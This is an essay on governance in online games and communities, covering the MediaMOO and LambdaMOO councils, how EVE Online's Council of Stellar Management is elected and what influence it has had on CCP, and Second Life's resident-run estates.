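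In her talk for MIT, Bruckman blamed herself for much of what followed. She had set up the elections but left the councillors to work out their own procedure. One of them insisted on consensus, and the others could not vote to abandon it because that would have required consensus too. The councillors did not share enough values or goodwill to make this work, and even minor questions took a very long time. The software recounted the votes every hour, so constituents could remove a councillor almost at once. She had hoped this would make councillors accountable, but it did not shorten the arguments.

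One of the council's first problems was an accusation of sexual harassment made by a councillor, and she only partly withdrew from the discussion. Bruckman did not name the people involved, so the case may or may not have been connected with SamIAm. Admissions caused a second long argument, because some members thought an online community should not turn people away. Michael Day, a councillor with a full-time job, wrote to Bruckman that he had answered objections once, briefly, and was then outshouted by people with more time to post.

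In June 1994 some of SamIAm's accusers on LambdaMOO were also councillors on MediaMOO, and they asked its council to exclude him there too. Stivale thought they were assuming that he must have done on MediaMOO anything he had done on LambdaMOO. The council agreed to exclude him, although nobody had given it authority over such cases, and Bruckman accepted its decision. Late that month she opened a public discussion. When people began to suspect that the charges were unproven and that some councillors had a conflict of interest, she overturned the decision and readmitted him. This made no practical difference to SamIAm, whose owner had already promised to stay away.

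Bruckman's reversal corrected what looks like an unfair decision, but it also showed the councillors how little their decisions counted. Members argued all summer about what the council was for. Stivale reports that the council dissolved itself in late summer because the work had become too much for a body with only a vague advisory role. Bruckman dated the end to September and said "we eventually did dismantle the experiment". Both accounts could be true if everyone was tired of the council. A committee that advised her on membership applications survived.

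MediaMOO did well without the council for a while. In a chapter of *Building Virtual Communities* (Renninger and Shumar, 2002), Bruckman and Carlos Jensen judged that it thrived until about 1996 and had fallen into disuse by 1998. They listed five causes, including outdated technology and the leaders' fading enthusiasm, but not the council. The largest was the departure of a group of writing teachers who had made up between a third and a half of the active members. The teachers wanted to bring their students, but MediaMOO's admissions policy excluded them. Because Bruckman founded MediaMOO, the list may leave things out, but it fits the dates, since the council ended about two years before the decline began.

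### What went wrong?

Bruckman argued in 1996 that LambdaMOO's democracy had failed as a way of governing. Anyone could propose a measure, so nobody was responsible for making the measures fit together, and one ballot undid another. People with little else to do dominated the discussion, and sensible people kept away. 50 Years of Text Games supports part of this, reporting that many core members gradually stopped logging in as the politics grew more hostile. But LambdaMOO's voters had passed dozens of ballots, and MediaMOO's politics turned just as bitter even though it had elected representatives, real names and a membership restricted to researchers. Bruckman thought the stakes on MediaMOO were too low for most people to bother, while a few used the arguments to work off anger about their own lives.

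Stivale concluded that residents had never really governed and that the wizards' 1996 statement only made the existing top-down rule official. Tchinek had already brought a case in late 1995 contesting Curtis's right to create the ballot system without asking anyone. Mnookin called the arrangement a "partly democratic technocracy" because the wizards kept control of the code. Bruckman similarly said there could be no real democracy unless the members owned the machine.

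Stivale's reading goes a little too far, because the wizards did give up some power. For more than three years they held back, carried out ballots and sometimes used arbitration themselves. But the reading does explain how easily they took that power back. They announced the new direction in a single post, as Curtis had announced the old one, and residents did not vote on either change first.

Others thought the system was badly designed but could be repaired. The two arbitrators in Tchinek's case, for example, told LambdaMOO to fix arbitration. Arbitrators could have been required to publish the charges, and voters could have barred ballots against named individuals. A limit on how many cases one person could open would have stopped Tchinek's trick. On MediaMOO, a rule for majority voting might have spared the council months of argument. Such changes would probably have made judgments fairer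 and quarrels fewer, and might have stopped some of the harassment. But the wizards would still have controlled the computer, so they could have withdrawn even a well-designed system with the same post.

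## How is EVE Online's council elected, and what is it entitled to?

CCP promised EVE Online's players only that it would listen to a small elected council, the Council of Stellar Management (CSM). Unlike Curtis at LambdaMOO, it kept every decision about the game for itself. This arrangement has lasted far longer than LambdaMOO's. The council began work in 2008, and players elected its twenty-first term, CSM21, in November 2026.

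EVE Online is a spaceship game of trade, industry and war whose players share one universe, New Eden. Players form corporations, which join into alliances with their own leaders, diplomats and fleets. In high-security space, or "high sec", the game's police destroy anyone who attacks another ship without a legal reason. Low sec offers less protection and null sec offers none. Alliances fight over null sec, claim its star systems and earn much of their income there.

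Null sec alliances vote as blocs because their leaders want to hear early about changes to the rules for holding territory, which can undo months of work. They can organise this because they have chat channels and members who are used to following orders. Before an election, they circulate a ranked list of candidates for members to copy. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that organised voting had won seats for several big players in territorial warfare. After the 2017 election, Imperium News wrote that power groups dictated most ballots to some extent, depending on their agreements with each other. The site shares its name with Goonswarm's coalition, the Imperium, so it was partly describing its own side.

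### Why CCP proposed an elected council

Boing Boing traced the council to a 2007 scandal in which a CCP developer had favoured his own alliance. CCP's white paper on the council doesn't mention the scandal. According to the paper, designers discussed some kind of representative body as early as 2001, and the community manager, Valery Massey, set up a short-lived appointed council in 2003. CCP chose its members by criteria such as the size of their corporation and their visibility on the forums. They met developers in a text chat, which Massey found slow and rather dry, and assembling each council took a lot of time.

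Kjartan Pierre Emilsson of CCP then suggested democratic voting in a lecture at the company's 2005 fan convention. When CCP revived the council in 2007, it chose elections "to ensure uncensored input from the players". The idea therefore predated the scandal, but the scandal may explain why CCP acted when it did and why it stopped choosing the members itself, since players who suspected the company of favouritism were unlikely to trust a council it had picked.

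CCP presented a draft at its 2007 convention and asked scholars and industry veterans to comment. In two weeks of voting that ended on 16 May 2008, votes from almost 25,000 accounts elected nine delegates and two alternates. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *EVE Online* (2008), which carried CCP's press release, the nine lived in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Denmark, and were to meet the company in Reykjavik that June.

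### What the council may do

CCP's *What is this Council of Stellar Management anyway?* set out the original procedure for raising topics with the company. Any player could post a topic on the forum, where it had to stay open for at least seven days. A delegate could then bring it to a council meeting, and if a majority agreed, it went to CCP. The council could send in topics by mail twice during its term and discuss them at one meeting in Iceland. CCP would publish its replies.

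The council had to discuss any topic that 5 per cent of the voters supported. At the 2008 turnout, that would have been about 1,250 accounts. The rule put pressure on the delegates but not on CCP, because a majority of delegates could still decline to pass the topic on to CCP. CCP also stated that the council had no "formal powers" within the company.

CCP has changed most of these rules since. The dates below show when each change took effect or, if that is unclear, when CCP last described the rule.

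| | 2008 | Latest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine elected, plus two alternates | Ten elected and two picked by CCP (since 2023) |
| Length of term | Six months | Twelve months on average (by about 2016) |
| Limit on service | Two terms | Three years, then a year off (since 2020) |
| Meetings in Iceland | One per term | One per term, lasting five days (since 2020) |
| Other contact | Topics by mail, twice per term | Slack messages and meetings with developers (2025) |
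| Ballot | One candidate | Up to ten, ranked (ranking since 2013) |
| Accounts that may vote | At least 30 days old | Paid for, and active for at least 60 days (2025) |
| Formal power over the game | None | None |

The undated white paper describes a council of fourteen, four of them with guaranteed places at every meeting in Iceland, which matches the council in CCP's *CSM 11 Election Results* (2016). By then delegates had far better access than those of 2008. From the term that began in 2014, they could use the company's internal planning tools and follow the development schedule. Under the white paper, they had a weekly meeting with CCP's community staff, received recordings of many other meetings, and could contact individual developers directly. The paper states that delegates "do not vote on features directly". CCP's *CSM 20* (2025), a call for candidates, describes constant contact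 over Slack, a messaging service.

In return, each delegate's confidentiality agreement covers everything on CCP's planning tools unless the company says otherwise, and even an accidental leak is a breach. The white paper does not repeat the 5 per cent rule or the promise to publish answers. Delegates can raise a matter more easily than in 2008, but ordinary players have lost a formal way to make them do so and can see less of what happens after a matter is raised.

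CCP can immediately dismiss a delegate and permanently bar them from the council for a material breach of the game's licence, the terms of service or the confidentiality agreement. It has used this power. The white paper rules out warnings and "first strikes", and its section on removal provides for no appeal or player vote. Delegates can also start the removal of a colleague who has been inactive for more than one release cycle, roughly four to six weeks. If enough of the term is left, CCP reruns the election count without the departed member to find a replacement.

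CCP began choosing two council members itself in 2023. It said in *CSM 18 Announcement & Key Dates* (2023) that it would pick them from the candidates who finished between 11th and 20th, mainly for knowledge useful to its development plans. It argued that voters lost nothing, because they still elected ten members. CCP kept the change the next year, calling it "a resounding success" in *CSM 19* (2024).

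Voters kept their ten seats, but CCP appoints the other two members, and its stated criterion favours people who know about what it already plans to build. For CSM21, it picked a specialist in the game's economy and Switch 4, a player from low sec. Switch 4 fits the criterion because EVE's expansions that year concentrated on low sec. wilhelm2451 (2026), a Goonswarm member who blogs as Wilhelm Arcturus, suspected in *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* that CCP wanted an ally against null sec. He offered no evidence for this beyond Switch 4's alliance. His blog is still a useful record of the elections, and its total for 2025 matches CCP's.

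### Who may stand and who may vote

Candidates must be adults with an account more than 60 days old. They give CCP their real name and proof of identity, pass a check for past rule violations, and post answers to four questions on the forum. *The Road to CSM21* (wilhelm2451, 2026) calls this an "extremely low bar". CCP announced 54 candidates for CSM21, of whom 53 appeared on the final ballot.

The check gives CCP some influence over the result. In 2018, members of Pandemic Legion, an alliance that had invested heavily in ships with armour, wanted to keep out Creecher Viprio because he argued for ships that relied on shields. They went looking for grounds to disqualify him and found chat logs in which he had used racial slurs. CCP could confirm the logs from its own records, so it had a good reason to remove him, and it did so while voting was under way. Nosy Gamer's *Analyzing The CSM 13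 Election Round By Round* (2019) reran the count with his votes included and found that he would have won a seat.

Each paid account gets one vote, so a person who pays for three accounts has three votes, as CCP acknowledged in 2008. wilhelm2451 (2026) wrote in *Friday EVE Online Bullet Points about the Next Expansion* that he had two active accounts, and that anyone who owns a capital ship, one of the game's largest vessels, needs two. Free accounts cannot vote, although their owners can stand for election. According to *Timeline for CSM 14 Election*, an unofficial guide, this is because people could create free accounts in bulk to rig the result. Limiting votes to paid accounts makes that expensive, but it also gives more votes to people who spend more on the game.

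### Counting the votes

Before 2013, each account voted for one candidate, and the candidates with the most votes won. Many votes had no effect on the result. CCP's *CSM 7* results for 2012 show Gianturco, who played as The Mittani, winning with 10,058 votes, while the last of the fourteen delegates needed only 1,282. CCP's *CSM8 Election Statistics* calculates how many votes had mattered by excluding those for losing candidates and those that any winner received beyond the last winner's total. This left 17,948 of 59,109 votes, or 30 per cent.

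CCP replaced this with a single transferable vote, in which a ballot can help elect several candidates. The count works like this:

1. Each voter ranks up to ten candidates. In 2013 the limit was fourteen.
2. A program assigns every ballot to its first choice and calculates the quota, the number of votes that guarantees a seat.
3. A candidate who reaches the quota wins and keeps only that many votes. The rest pass to the next choices of everyone who voted for the winner, with each ballot reduced to the same fraction of a vote.
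4. If seats are still empty after these transfers, the program eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. It then starts again with full ballots, as though that person had never stood.
5. These rounds continue until ten candidates have won or only ten are left.

Restarting the count after each elimination is the distinguishing feature of the Wright system, named after Jack Wright, a former president of the Proportional Representation Society of Australia. The quota also falls from round to round because the program ignores ballots that list no remaining candidates.

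CCP's *CSM 20* (2025), the notice that opened that year's vote, named the Wright system as the variant of the single transferable vote in use, although the player-maintained EVE University Wiki's *Council of Stellar Management* states that CCP does not specify one. The wiki also states that past elections used the Droop quota, which is the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, with any fraction dropped and one added. Nosy Gamer's figures for 2018 agree with this, since the quota for ten seats began at 9.09 per cent of the vote, or one eleventh.

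Players can check the vote count themselves, but they must trust CCP about which accounts were eligible. CCP Dolan (2013), in *CSM8 Elections Dates and Wright STV Voting Code*, released the counting program before the first election that used it. Trebor Daehdoow, a former council member, independently wrote his own version and got identical output on several test files. CCP was still publishing the ballots and the program in 2025.

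### Three seats from one ballot in 2026

Players cast 32,675 votes for CSM21's ten elected seats. The initial Droop quota was 2,971 votes. At most ten candidates could reach it, because eleven would have needed 32,681 votes in total.

The real quota in 2026 may have been a little lower. The 30,814 votes cast in 2022 should have produced a quota of 2,802, but Imperium News' *CSM 17 Results Announced* reported 2,661, the figure from CCP's livestream. About 1,500 ballots must have been excluded before the first round, perhaps because they were blank or invalid. If the same share was excluded in 2026, the quota was about 2,820.

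Goonswarm got 6,470 accounts to cast the same ballot, which is about 2.2 quotas, or 2.3 with the lower figure. Suppose all of them ranked three Goonswarm candidates at the top and nobody else voted for those three. The first candidate would start with 6,470 votes, keep the quota of 2,971 and pass on 3,499, so each ballot would then be worth 0.54 of a vote. The second would keep 2,971 of those and pass on 528, leaving the third 2,443 votes short of the quota.

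Other voters can fill that gap. Some rank the third candidate first, and others list him below a candidate who is later eliminated. Outsiders who vote for the first two Goonswarm candidates also help. Every ballot for a winner loses the same fraction of its value, so each extra supporter leaves more of the bloc's votes for the next name on its list.

In the 2018 election, for example, Nosy Gamer reports that a bloc of 4,988 ballots listed the same four Goonswarm candidates in the same order. These ballots came to less than 1.9 quotas, too few to elect two people on their own. But their first choice, Aryth, also had about 1,650 votes from outside the bloc, by calculation from the transfers, so the bloc's ballots kept 60 per cent of their value after electing him. Merkelchen won next, which left 979 votes' worth of the bloc's ballots for Innominate, who had support of his own and reached 2,156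 votes by the end of the first round. He crossed the quota around round 30, as other candidates dropped out and the quota fell.

The 2026 result follows the same pattern. Zintage Enaka and hyprviper1 of Goonswarm won in the first round, and Sopleb, also of Goonswarm, won in round 22. The last three seats were filled in round 43, when only eleven candidates remained.

In 2026 Goonswarm won three of the ten elected seats with 6,470 ballots, just under 20 per cent of the total. But that count includes only accounts that followed the list. In 2018, 4,988 ballots matched for the first four places, while some 6,564 contained a combination of the Imperium's official candidates. If the gap was similar in 2026, Goonswarm's share of the seats was closer to its real support.

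Two smaller blocs also won one seat each with far less than a quota. Fraternity's suggested ballot was used by 2,029 accounts and Brave's by 1,081. Together the three blocs cast 29 per cent of the votes and won five of the ten elected seats. Null sec candidates won six of the ten.

The voting system rewards groups of any size whose members rank one another's candidates. In 2018 wormhole players, who live in a hidden region of space without permanent routes, had two strong candidates, ExookiZ and the Russian player Tifida. When Tifida went out, 473 of Tifida's 754 ballots listed no one else still in the race. Only 31 passed to ExookiZ, who was eliminated in the next round. A shared list of candidates to rank would probably have won wormhole players a seat.

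### Turnout

The table gives the number of votes cast, with one vote per account. The figures for 2008, 2012, 2013, 2017, 2019 and 2025 come from CCP, the last three from *A closer look at the CSM 12 election results* (CCP Guard, 2017), *CSM 14 has been elected!* (CCP Dopamine, 2019) and *Here's Your CSM 20!* (CCP, 2025). The figures for 2010, 2011, 2020 and 2021 come from *Fun facts about CSM 16 election results* (Nosy Gamer, 2021), and wilhelm2451 compiled the rest from CCP's announcements.

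| Council | Year | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| CSM1 | 2008 | almost 25,000 |
| CSM5 | 2010 | 39,433 |
| CSM6 | 2011 | 49,096 |
| CSM7 | 2012 | 59,109 |
| CSM8 | 2013 | 49,702 |
| CSM12 | 2017 | 31,274 |
| CSM14 | 2019 | 32,994 |
| CSM15 | 2020 | 36,120 |
| CSM16 | 2021 | 38,086 |
| CSM17 | 2022 | 30,814 |
| CSM18 | 2023 | 47,155 |
| CSM19 | 2024 | 35,701 |
| CSM20 | 2025 | 49,870 |
| CSM21 | 2026 | 32,675 |

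Turnout can be roughly estimated only for the first election. CCP claimed more than 220,000 subscribers in May 2008, so about 11 per cent of accounts voted. Turnout among eligible accounts was slightly higher, because the subscriber count included accounts less than 30 days old. CCP's *CSM5 Election* results described the 2010 vote as a record in both number and share. CCP's announcements for the 2017 and 2025 elections give the number of votes but not the number of eligible accounts.

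The 2025 vote total was the second highest ever, but the next year's was a third lower. In 2025, CCP had kept the polls open for two weeks instead of one and given a free frigate, a small ship, to every account that voted. Players could collect a frigate for each account they owned, so part of that year's rise may have come from the same people voting with more of their accounts.

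## When has EVE Online's council changed what the company did?

EVE Online's council cannot order CCP to do anything, so its influence shows only in decisions that CCP would probably have made differently without it. Most of the people who have described such decisions worked for CCP or sat on the council. An exception is Jessica Ireland, who studied the council for her master's thesis in anthropology at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, *"Democracy" in a Virtual World* (2013). She joined a corporation of about 1,700 active players in 2012. She contacted delegates through the game's mail, found other players by referral and interviewed a few CCP developers, mostly over Skype or in text chat.

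She left most of her informants unnamed, because pseudonyms would not have hidden people so well known in the game. Delegates' confidentiality agreements also limited what they could tell her. Her informants seem to have spoken frankly, but readers often cannot tell who made a claim or what that person stood to gain from it.

### The first summits

The nine delegates of the first council flew to Reykjavik for a summit with CCP in June 2008. CCP took them to Þingvellir, the plain where Iceland's medieval parliament met, and its economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, called them "the first chieftains of the Internet". Their only formal task was to set the summit's agenda. Hilmar Pétursson, CCP's chief executive, considered this their biggest power at the start and expected their influence to grow if they raised issues that mattered to players.

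The delegates first had to agree on how to run their own meetings. According to Engadget's *EVE Evolved*, some of them clashed with their chairman, Jade Constantine. The delegates settled on a rule that surprised CCP, that whoever raised a topic would chair its discussion.

In the spring of 2009 Pétur Óskarsson, the CCP researcher who ran the project, told Engadget that delegates had raised 128 topics in almost a year. CCP had implemented 20 of them, about one in six, and rejected 9, mostly because a small change would have taken too much technical work. It had put 97 into its backlog, the list of work waiting for developers, or changed their priority there. One of Ireland's informants remembered a worse record, with over 150 issues submitted and "maybe 10" dealt with. He gave no date, and he may have had a stricter idea than CCP of what counted. By either count, CCP had not implemented most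 of the council's requests, and a member of the third council publicly begged the company, "Please use us!"

The council's clearest early success was the skill queue, which came with the Apocrypha expansion in 2009. EVE's characters learn skills one at a time and in real time, which can take months, and players used to have to log in to start each new one. The queue let them line up several. Óskarsson said CCP knew that some players wanted this but gave it priority only after the council explained how much it mattered to them. He may have overstated the council's influence, since CCP liked to show that it was useful. But his account is plausible, because the request did not conflict with anything the company wanted.

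The council had a smaller part in the starbase affair. In December 2008 CCP uncovered a fault in the game that players had exploited to create valuable materials out of nothing in structures they owned. CCP showed its report on the exploit to the council first, revised it in response to the delegates' comments, and then published it. Óskarsson said this helped CCP find out what players would misunderstand. He did not claim that the delegates influenced the investigation or any penalties.

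It still made sense to show the council a report on cheating. After the 2007 scandal over a developer who had helped his own alliance, CCP set up an internal affairs department to catch employees who abused their positions, and each council visited it. Engadget thought this had gone a long way towards restoring players' trust.

### Lag and unfinished features

During the fourth council's term, CCP made the council a "stakeholder", its developers' word for groups with a say in planning. Neilson, a player and guest columnist who sat in on some meetings in December 2010, took this to mean that delegates had an equal say with CCP's own teams (*An inside look at EVE Online's CSM*). Stephan Pirson, a delegate quoted in Thomsen's *The Politics of Creative Ownership* (2011), described a weaker role, in which the council gave a CCP employee a ranked list of requests and he argued for them in planning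 meetings. Pirson thought the employee did a good job, but the delegates could not answer other teams' arguments or change their own position as the discussion went on.

Before the summit of June 2010, a delegate called Dierdra Vaal proposed that CCP finish and repair the features it had neglected. The proposal won more support on the forum than any other the council had put forward. Players then learned from the summit's minutes that CCP did not plan to return to older features for about eighteen months, until it had released Dust 514, a separate game, and Incarna, a large expansion of EVE. They filled the forums and their blogs with complaints.

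Over the next six months CCP changed its plans in several ways:

- It formed a team to reduce lag, the delay that had made large battles unplayable since the previous December. On 30 October more than 3,200 pilots fought in one star system, slowly but without crashing the server.
- It released its next expansion in three stages to leave more time for polish. The first stage consisted of small fixes, many of them from council proposals.
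- It withdrew a plan to let players pay for attribute remaps, which change how fast a character learns, with an item that they could buy for real money.

Neilson credited the council with a large part of this. John Turbefield of CCP's research department also told Thomsen that the council was a key reason for the priority given to lag and for the staged releases. Since the company and the delegates agree, they are probably right, though both wanted the council to look effective. But the delegates had failed to persuade CCP at the June summit, and the company acted after the published minutes had shown everyone else its answer. CCP also had its own reason to fix lag, because players who cannot fight large battles have less reason to keep paying.

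The council's role is easier to see in the plan that CCP withdrew. CCP's creative director mentioned the idea in an interview in October, and some players objected that it would give people with money an unfair advantage. Delegates took the objection to CCP, which quickly dropped the plan. Nothing had been built or sold yet, so CCP lost little by doing so.

By December 2010, CCP used summits to brief delegates as well as to hear from them. Its *CSM meeting minutes* for that month open with an employee's overview of plans for EVE's websites. In another session that month, delegates and developers spent three hours discussing how to improve null sec.

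### The revolt of 2011

CCP released Incarna in June 2011, after five years of work. It gave players' characters bodies and a room to walk around in, the Captain's Quarters, which replaced the hangar where players had viewed their ships. It also added a shop for vanity items, the Noble Exchange. A monocle cost $68, and other players could see it only in the wearer's portrait.

CCP had consulted the fifth council about both Incarna and virtual goods. According to Ireland, the delegates raised serious concerns at the December summit, got no proper response and published an open letter about it shortly before their term ended in the spring. The council had the power to be informed and to raise concerns, but CCP went ahead with its plans anyway.

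Then someone leaked an internal newsletter with an article called "Greed is Good?", which debated whether CCP should sell items that would help players progress. Such sales would undo the advantage of people who had spent years training their characters. MCV's *Eve Online uproar went too far, says company CEO Hilmar Pétursson* reports that Pétursson later complained of a misinterpretation. Engadget's *CCP responds to monoclegate, reaches consensus with players* (2011) reports that someone also leaked an internal email, and that a developer's blog post in reply made things worse. About 1,500 players stopped fighting one another and attacked a monument at Jita, the game's main trade hub. PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage* describes in-game protests on an unprecedented scale.

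CCP flew the newly elected sixth council, chaired by Gianturco, to Iceland, partly because the news had spread to the mainstream press, according to Gamereactor's *The Trial of Eve Online*. *CSM Special Summit* (CCP Xhagen, 2011) dated the meeting to 30 June and 1 July and listed three topics: the Captain's Quarters, the Noble Exchange and CCP's wider plans for selling virtual goods. CCP gave a longer list, ranging from the game's performance to "ship spinning", players' habit of idly turning their ships in the old hangar.

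CCP and the council both announced an agreement. CCP's senior producer, Arnar Hrafn Gylfason, said the shop would sell only vanity items. GameWatcher's *EVE Online to sell vanity items only as micro transactions* (2011) quoted an assurance that there were "no plans, and have been no plans" to sell anything that would break the game. CCP showed the delegates its plans in confidence, and Gianturco wrote that they were convinced, according to Shacknews' *EVE Online microtransactions no threat, community reps conclude*. PC Gamer's *Eve Online emergency Incarna meeting* described the agreement as uneasy and the two sides' statements as very different in tone.

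The council's effect on CCP's plans is unclear. If CCP had never planned to sell advantages, the delegates changed nothing on that point, but they inspected the plans and told players that the company was telling the truth. If some managers did want to sell advantages, as the newsletter suggests, the meeting may have stopped them. In either case, CCP benefited from having the delegates vouch for it, because players trusted them more than they trusted the company.

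### Why did CCP change course?

The dispute continued after the accord. CCP normally published minutes soon after a summit, but this time it took more than two months. CCP Xhagen said the delay arose because many people had to agree on a sensitive document. Ireland's informants said that CCP's staff had tried to put marketing language into the minutes, and that the delegates refused to approve them and told the press they were unhappy. When the minutes came out, Constantine, the first council's chairman, thought they showed that the council had reported players' anger and the company had decided to carry on regardless.

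The order of events matters for working out what moved CCP:

1. On 1 July the emergency summit ended with an accord.
2. On 9 September CCP published the minutes.
3. About three weeks later, according to Ireland, CCP had lost about 8 per cent of its accounts.
4. On 5 October Pétursson published an apology, which Ten Ton Hammer's *CCP CEO Apologizes to EVE Players, New Expansion Announced* (2011) reported together with plans for the winter expansion.
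5. That autumn CCP laid off 20 per cent of its staff worldwide and turned its attention back to spaceships. In November it released an expansion, Crucible, that met many of the council's demands.

In *CCP Apologizes For Drastic EVE Online Changes*, Orland (2011) summarised Pétursson's apology as an admission that CCP had introduced avatars and virtual goods before they were ready. Rock Paper Shotgun's *CCP CEO Says A Big Sorry* reprinted a passage in which Pétursson wrote that warnings from "very smart people both at CCP and in the community" had gone unheeded. He told players that they had spoken with their words and their actions. He could hardly have meant only the council, and the actions probably included cancelling subscriptions, which costs a company money.

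Several of Ireland's informants attributed CCP's change of course to bad press and lost subscriptions. One said "CCP only pays attention to the media" and pointed out that the fifth council's open letter had achieved nothing. The dates support this explanation, because the delegates had made their arguments in December and again at the emergency summit, but CCP announced the change only after many players had stopped paying.

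Ireland gave the council more credit. The sixth council included leaders of large alliances who already knew games journalists and were used to fighting propaganda wars, and she argued that they deliberately directed the press at CCP. CCP was also vulnerable. It had come through Iceland's 2008 bank collapse well because its customers lived abroad, and she thought this had made its managers overconfident. It was relying on EVE's revenue while it developed two other games, so it could not ignore a fall in subscriptions for long.

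Her account "borrows heavily" from Gianturco's own blog, as she acknowledged in a note, so the claim that the council used the press so skilfully comes partly from the man who would deserve the praise. I think CCP changed course when it did because it had lost subscriptions, and the council helped shape the new direction. Delegates had been asking for better spaceships and fewer distractions since 2010, so CCP already had a list of requests to work from when it needed to win customers back.

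Some of the players who left came back. MCV's *Eve returns to growth after summer protests* reported that CCP had more active players than a year earlier, but had not ended 2011 above its pre-protest peak.

### Gianturco's case for the council

In March 2012 Gianturco published an argument that player councils restrain developers' hubris. In passages quoted in Game Developer's *Letting players govern* (2012), he said EVE's council mostly acted as a "sanity check" for mid-level developers, none of whom could know every part of so complicated a game. Sometimes, he said, it also put outside pressure on senior managers who overruled both customers and their own designers. He thought the council had proved that its sponsoring company could not co-opt it.

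The everyday part of his case is well supported. Guðmundsson, the economist, said in 2009 that developers were asking him and Óskarsson what the council would think of an idea, and Turbefield told Thomsen that delegates provided "vital reality checks". This kind of influence is hard to trace because a developer who drops a bad idea after a private conversation has no reason to announce it.

His claim about pressure depends almost entirely on the events of 2011. He wrote that a council could turn players' dissatisfaction into action that affects a company's balance sheet, which in effect means organising players to leave. That works only if they are already angry enough to do so. The council can also help a company under attack. At the emergency summit, he and the other delegates vouched for plans that players were not allowed to see.

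The next council, the seventh, took a gentler approach. Ireland reports that it worked with a single development team on a new bounty hunting system and published more than a hundred pages of summit minutes. A quarter of the way through the term, players were already calling the council a failure. She concluded that EVE's players respect a council most when it behaves like an alliance at war, and struggle to see the point of one that gets on with the company.

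Turnout gives her argument some support. By her figures, it was 7.36 per cent of eligible accounts for the fourth council and 16.63 per cent for the seventh, which players elected a few months after CCP's apology. It fell to 12.12 per cent for the eighth. That election also introduced ranked ballots, which put some people off, and candidates complained that CCP had barely promoted it.

### Who holds the delegates to account?

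Players remembered the sixth council as the most productive, but it was also the hardest for them to observe. It abolished its weekly meetings and its votes on players' proposals. Delegates instead talked to developers in a private Skype channel and presented a single position to the public. One informant told Ireland that the chairman was "basically puppeteering" the others, because nobody outside could tell what any of them thought. The secrecy probably made developers more willing to talk, but it left voters with little information for judging their own delegate.

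CCP watches delegates closely, and most of the known cases concern how they handled information. Larkonis Trassler, a member of the third council, used what he had learned at CCP's offices to make a profit in the game. Engadget reported that CCP found out at once and that he stepped down. Robert Woodhead, a later delegate, told Thomsen that Trassler had confessed and apologised, and blamed a few beers. CCP caught him through new procedures against insider dealing, which it had introduced because of its own employee. By June 2011 CCP had also forced one delegate out for breaking the confidentiality agreement.

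Gianturco lost the chair in 2012 for a different reason. He had won the seventh council election with ten thousand votes, and at that time the candidate with the most votes automatically became chairman. Ireland records in a note that the council's original chairman stepped down after remarks at Fanfest, EVE's annual convention, that spring. The remarks had embarrassed the institution. Seleene, a former CCP developer, took over. The council's rules later changed so that delegates chose their own officers.

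Early in 2013 an often absent member of the same council, Darius III, leaked logs from the Skype channel, claiming they showed misconduct by a developer. Most players dismissed this as a bid for attention. Another delegate, Hans Jagerblitzen, said the channel was largely social and much of the serious business happened elsewhere, so voters could learn little even from a leak about how the council dealt with CCP.

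In 2019 CCP removed a delegate called Brisc Rubal over an alleged leak and later withdrew the accusation. Because there is no right of appeal, a delegate in his position has to rely on the company to reconsider its own decision, and he has trouble defending himself in public if the evidence is confidential. CCP needs to be able to remove delegates if it is going to show outsiders its plans, but this makes the company both accuser and judge of people whose job is to criticise it.

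### New owners and new cuts

CCP had already caused trouble in 2011 by proposing to change jump bridges, which alliances used to move quickly and safely between their starbases in null sec. Many null sec players thought the fifth council knew too little about their part of the game to advise on it. According to Ireland, this was one reason the big alliances organised to take over the sixth.

Fifteen years later, the company made fast travel harder again. Alliances now link their systems with structures called Ansiblex jump gates, and the 2026 update Cradle of War made it more difficult for them to rush fleets across space. wilhelm2451 (2026) described the change as "nerfing", or weakening, null sec in *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems*. It is unclear whether delegates argued against the change or persuaded the company to soften it. If they did object,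 they did not stop it, although null sec alliances put more work into council elections than anyone else.

Pearl Abyss, a South Korean games company, bought CCP in 2018 for an estimated $180–225 million. In the spring of 2026, CCP's management bought it back for $120 million and renamed it Fenris Creations, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, took a minority stake. Pearl Abyss said that CCP's persistent operating losses had been a significant burden, but Pétursson wrote the next day that the company "remains profitable, with strong reserves". Both statements could be true if they covered different measures or periods, but wilhelm2451 thought Pétursson was not being honest with players.

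On 30 November 2026 Fenris announced that it was cutting staff in Reykjavik and consulting on cuts in London. Kaser (2026), in *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season*, reported that Fenris gave no numbers. A community manager said the cuts mainly affected two newer games, EVE Frontier and EVE Vanguard, and that the main EVE Online team was "minimally affected". The company said it would carry on with all three games.

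This resembles the layoffs of 2011, when CCP also had two other games in development and cut many jobs at the office working on one of them. In 2026, however, wilhelm2451 blamed the company's finances and its habit of chasing new ideas, and did not describe a revolt. That makes it a little more likely that financial problems would have forced CCP to retreat in 2011 even if the council had been less combative.

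It is not publicly known whether the council learned about the buyback, DeepMind's stake or the layoffs before other players did. The white paper describes access to planning tools and meetings with developers, which concern game development, and a company has strong reasons to keep a sale or layoffs secret. If Fenris did tell delegates, their confidentiality agreement would probably have stopped them from saying so, so their silence is not evidence either way. Fenris's statement on the layoffs, posted on X, thanked players for standing with it but did not mention the delegates they had elected that month.

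## What have Second Life's residents been able to govern?

In August 2004, a Linden Lab employee known as Robin Linden asked Second Life's residents about government. According to *building country 27* (2008), a resident's blog post, an overwhelming majority wanted none. They saw Second Life as a utopia where nobody had power over anyone else, and preferred to let the company manage it. A small group set up a government anyway, on its own land. That community, now the Confederation of Democratic Simulators, has passed laws, collected fees and banned people for more than twenty years. Unlike EVE Online's council, it can act within its own borders without asking the operator.

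### Regions and their holders

Linden Lab divides Second Life into regions, or "sims" (short for simulators), each covering 64 virtual acres. Residents can hold parcels on the mainland, which the company owns, or one resident can take on a whole private region. Either way, they rent the space from Linden Lab for a monthly fee called tier.

The holder of a private region can use controls called estate tools to assign parcels to other residents, take them back, ban people, reshape the ground and restart the region. Estate managers, whom the holder appoints, can do much of this too. According to the Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *Guide for New Citizens*, someone with only a parcel can ban people from it and send unwanted objects back to their owners.

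Linden Lab built these penalties into the software, so unlike Habitat's sheriff or LambdaMOO's arbitrators, anyone who controls a region can punish people there without the operator's help.

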